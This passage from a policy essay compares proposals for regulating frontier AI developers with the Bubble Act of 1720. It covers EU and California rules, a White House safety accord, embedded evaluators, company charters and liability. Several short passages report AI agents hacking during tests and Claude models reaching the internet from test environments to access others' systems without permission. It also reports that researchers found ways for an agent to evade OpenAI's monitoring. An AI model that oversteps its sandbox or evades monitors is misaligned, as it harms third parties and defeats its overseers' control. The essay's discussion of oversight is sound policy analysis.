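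The penalties are so severe that officials may not enforce them. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. The Bubble Act's penalties were also harsh, and promoters rarely faced them. A prosecutor may hesitate to ask a court to dissolve a company worth $1.5 trillion whose shares millions of savers hold through index funds. Smaller penalties might deter more if officials were more willing to impose them.

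### Rules on conduct in Europe and California

The European Union does not license frontier developers, but it sets duties for companies that sell general-purpose models there. The strictest apply to models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

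Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. At Anthropic's current rate of revenue, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion, far more than it would pay in a year under Hawley's minimum fine.

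The EU AI Act applies to any company that sells in the EU, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving its laboratory. It can avoid it by withholding a model from European customers. The developer would lose those sales, but the model could still harm people elsewhere, and Europeans too if it attacks computer systems across borders.

The Commission has yet to show how far it will use these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies had disclosed hacking by their AI agents during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can police models only once companies sell them.

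California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers.

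The revenue threshold works against the largest companies, whereas the Bubble Act favoured the chartered ones. The threshold for calculations is easier to escape. Suppose training a model takes 2 × 10²⁶ calculations this year, and better methods then cut that by two-thirds. An equally capable model would need about 0.7 × 10²⁶, which is below the threshold. The developer would have escaped the rule without reducing the danger, just as eighteenth-century companies changed their deeds without changing their business. A developer that already has a larger model stays covered, so this gap mainly helps newcomers.

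California also lets each developer write its own plan. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so a company can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Nothing suggests that the law caused this change, but the law does give developers' lawyers a reason to prefer vague commitments.

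### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four parts. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should test it as well. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

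*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposed a similar design earlier, with a team that reports directly to the board and is independent of senior managers. Without that independence, managers who want to release a model would be judging their own work.

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for safety controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same day, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

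The auditors will start work up to a month before the standards are due, and they have no deadline for finishing. Each company will also choose its own auditor, and an auditor that depends on a client for fees has a reason to be lenient. Investors can sue over false accounts, but the accord does not let anyone sue over a false audit report.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the accord's main author, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). He had discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner and circulated a draft before the signing. Trump's AI task force now oversees the accord. One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a backer of Leading the Future. These facts are a reason to watch for regulatory capture, but they are weak evidence of it, because officials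 often come from the industries they oversee and every signatory accepted an outside audit.

The accord also excludes no company. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, although they attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it, and they face no penalty. This would change if Congress turned the text into law, which the signatories said might eventually "make sense". A company that helped to write the voluntary version would already have the staff and procedures the law required, while a new company would have to put them in place before it had any revenue.

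Trump called the accord "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies had already taken or promised some of its steps. For those steps, the accord mainly adds a public date by which journalists can check whether each company has done what it said.

### Evaluators inside the companies

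Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord by letting outsiders work inside the companies. In October Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

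Such access can uncover problems that public documents would not show. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its AI agents in July 2026. They found several ways for an agent to evade it, and found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

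The Crown had no inspectors to watch companies like Case Billingsley's once they held a charter. Comparing METR to a bank examiner overstates its power, because an examiner works for a government that can close the bank. METR can publish a warning, but it cannot stop a training run, and no law obliges Anthropic to renew its access. Developers with something to hide would also be the least likely to invite METR in.

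### Company charters and trusts

Anthropic has also tried to limit itself through its ownership. Its stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". According to its prospectus, two groups choose its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the ordinary votes, which lets them choose the rest.

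Outside shareholders therefore cannot force the company to put profit first, even if they all vote together. No existing arrangement limits the influence of capital more clearly. But it protects the public only if the trustees are willing to act against the founders. The trustees' main power is over directors, so if they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they might have to replace enough directors for the board to overrule Dario Amodei.

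OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. OpenAI agreed to these terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have challenged the restructuring. The attorneys general are the nearest American equivalent to the Crown lawyers who threatened to cancel companies' charters in August 1720.

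A board's formal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough when the staff, the investors and the largest supplier oppose the decision, as they did at OpenAI in November 2023. After the non-profit's directors dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, with most of the old directors gone. Many employees stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares, which the dismissal had put in doubt, though they may also have believed that the directors were wrong.

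A company can also abandon its public purpose. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation the year before. Delaware lets only shareholders enforce the purpose of a public benefit corporation. They need 2 per cent of the shares, though shares worth $2 million are enough if the company is listed. Going public made it much easier to sue Anthropic over its purpose, since 2 per cent of the company would now cost about $30 billion. Judges will still usually defer to directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it.

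### Rules that would reach the money

A rule on first payments for shares, or on lending against them, could have slowed the boom of 1720. Few current proposals would affect investment so directly. The main exception is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. It would halt construction of data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

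Anthropic pays cloud companies only as they deliver computing power, so most of the immediate losses from the moratorium would fall on the companies building data centres and their lenders. Owners of finished data centres could charge higher rents, because demand would keep growing while supply did not. The largest developers could best afford those rents. The moratorium would protect the firms that had built or reserved capacity first, even though Sanders wants to restrain them. Builders could also move abroad, which Trump has suggested they would do if local opposition in the United States continued.

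American officials may already have some power over AI investment. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* reviews existing laws that the government could apply to frontier models. It considers the Defense Production Act, export controls and consumer protection law among the most promising, and foreign investment review somewhat less promising. The Crown likewise could already act against misused charters before the Bubble Act.

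None of the American bills or voluntary agreements described here limits how much a chip maker can invest in its own customers or how much a data centre builder can borrow. Such limits would protect investors from a crash but would do little to stop a well-funded developer from training a dangerous model.

### The case for permission in advance

The losses could be shared out after the crash of 1720, because much of the late buyers' money had gone to people who sold early and Parliament could take the directors' estates, but nobody could compensate the people who died on the Darien expeditions.

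Licensing is easiest to defend when harm can't be undone, because liability is weakest when the damage may exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a new model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, and a review that costs the developer $5 billion would remove the risk. The review would save the public $100 billion on average. But a developer worth $1.5 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1.5 billion. If it considered only its own money, it would skip the review, but a licensing authority could require it.

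After a few frauds, judges and investors know better what to look for, so a country can let companies start freely and punish the bad ones. That approach gives no protection against an accident the country would not survive. To prevent such an accident, a government should be willing to block some harmless models, just as it blocks some safe medicines while it waits for trials.

The case for licensing depends on officials being able to recognise a dangerous model. Anthropic has warned that its ability to measure its models' behaviour may decline, and a government office would probably know less than the company. If the office could not tell safe models from dangerous ones, its licences would do harm, because customers would trust them, as buyers in the 1690s trusted patents for machines that nobody had tested.

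An effective licence would also have to cover training and internal use, which means inspecting work that companies regard as their most valuable secret. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. A review 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent an attack during testing.

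A licence in one country does not stop a developer in another. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would therefore put an international body in charge. Under the draft, any AI development that breached the treaty's limits without the body's approval would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. In September the United States and China agreed only to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, so such a treaty is a long way off.

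### The case for disclosure and liability

Most harm from AI so far has been limited and at least partly reparable, such as hacked systems and a false tip to the police. A court can judge such harm after it happens, while a licensing office has to guess at it beforehand. An official who could approve or refuse a $1 trillion company's next model would also attract more lobbying than any minister did in 1720. Disclosure and liability rules apply to every company equally, so officials have no favours to grant, as they had none under the registration system of 1844.

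Liability does not require officials to define superintelligence or set a computing threshold. A developer is equally responsible for damage caused by a small model or a large one, which removes the advantage of staying just below the threshold. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on technology and society at Harvard, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing AI's harms requires "robust legal liability" and regulation, as well as changes to the race between developers.

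Courts may be able to partly solve the problem of disasters too large to pay for. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that, after a smaller accident, they also charge the developer for the larger one it risked. Suppose an AI agent causes $5 million of damage to a hospital's computers, and experts show that the same failure had a one in a million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The court would add the expected cost of that disaster, $10 million, to the $5 million in damages. The developer would then have a reason to fix the failure before it caused a disaster nobody could pay for.

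The proposal works only if small accidents come before large ones, courts can estimate such probabilities, and victims can find out what went wrong. Disclosure would help victims find out. California already requires incident reports, but they go to the state. EY describes a draft bill by two members of the House, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would add mandatory outside audits, national incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. An injured hospital could then use the audit as evidence if the developer had to hand it over.
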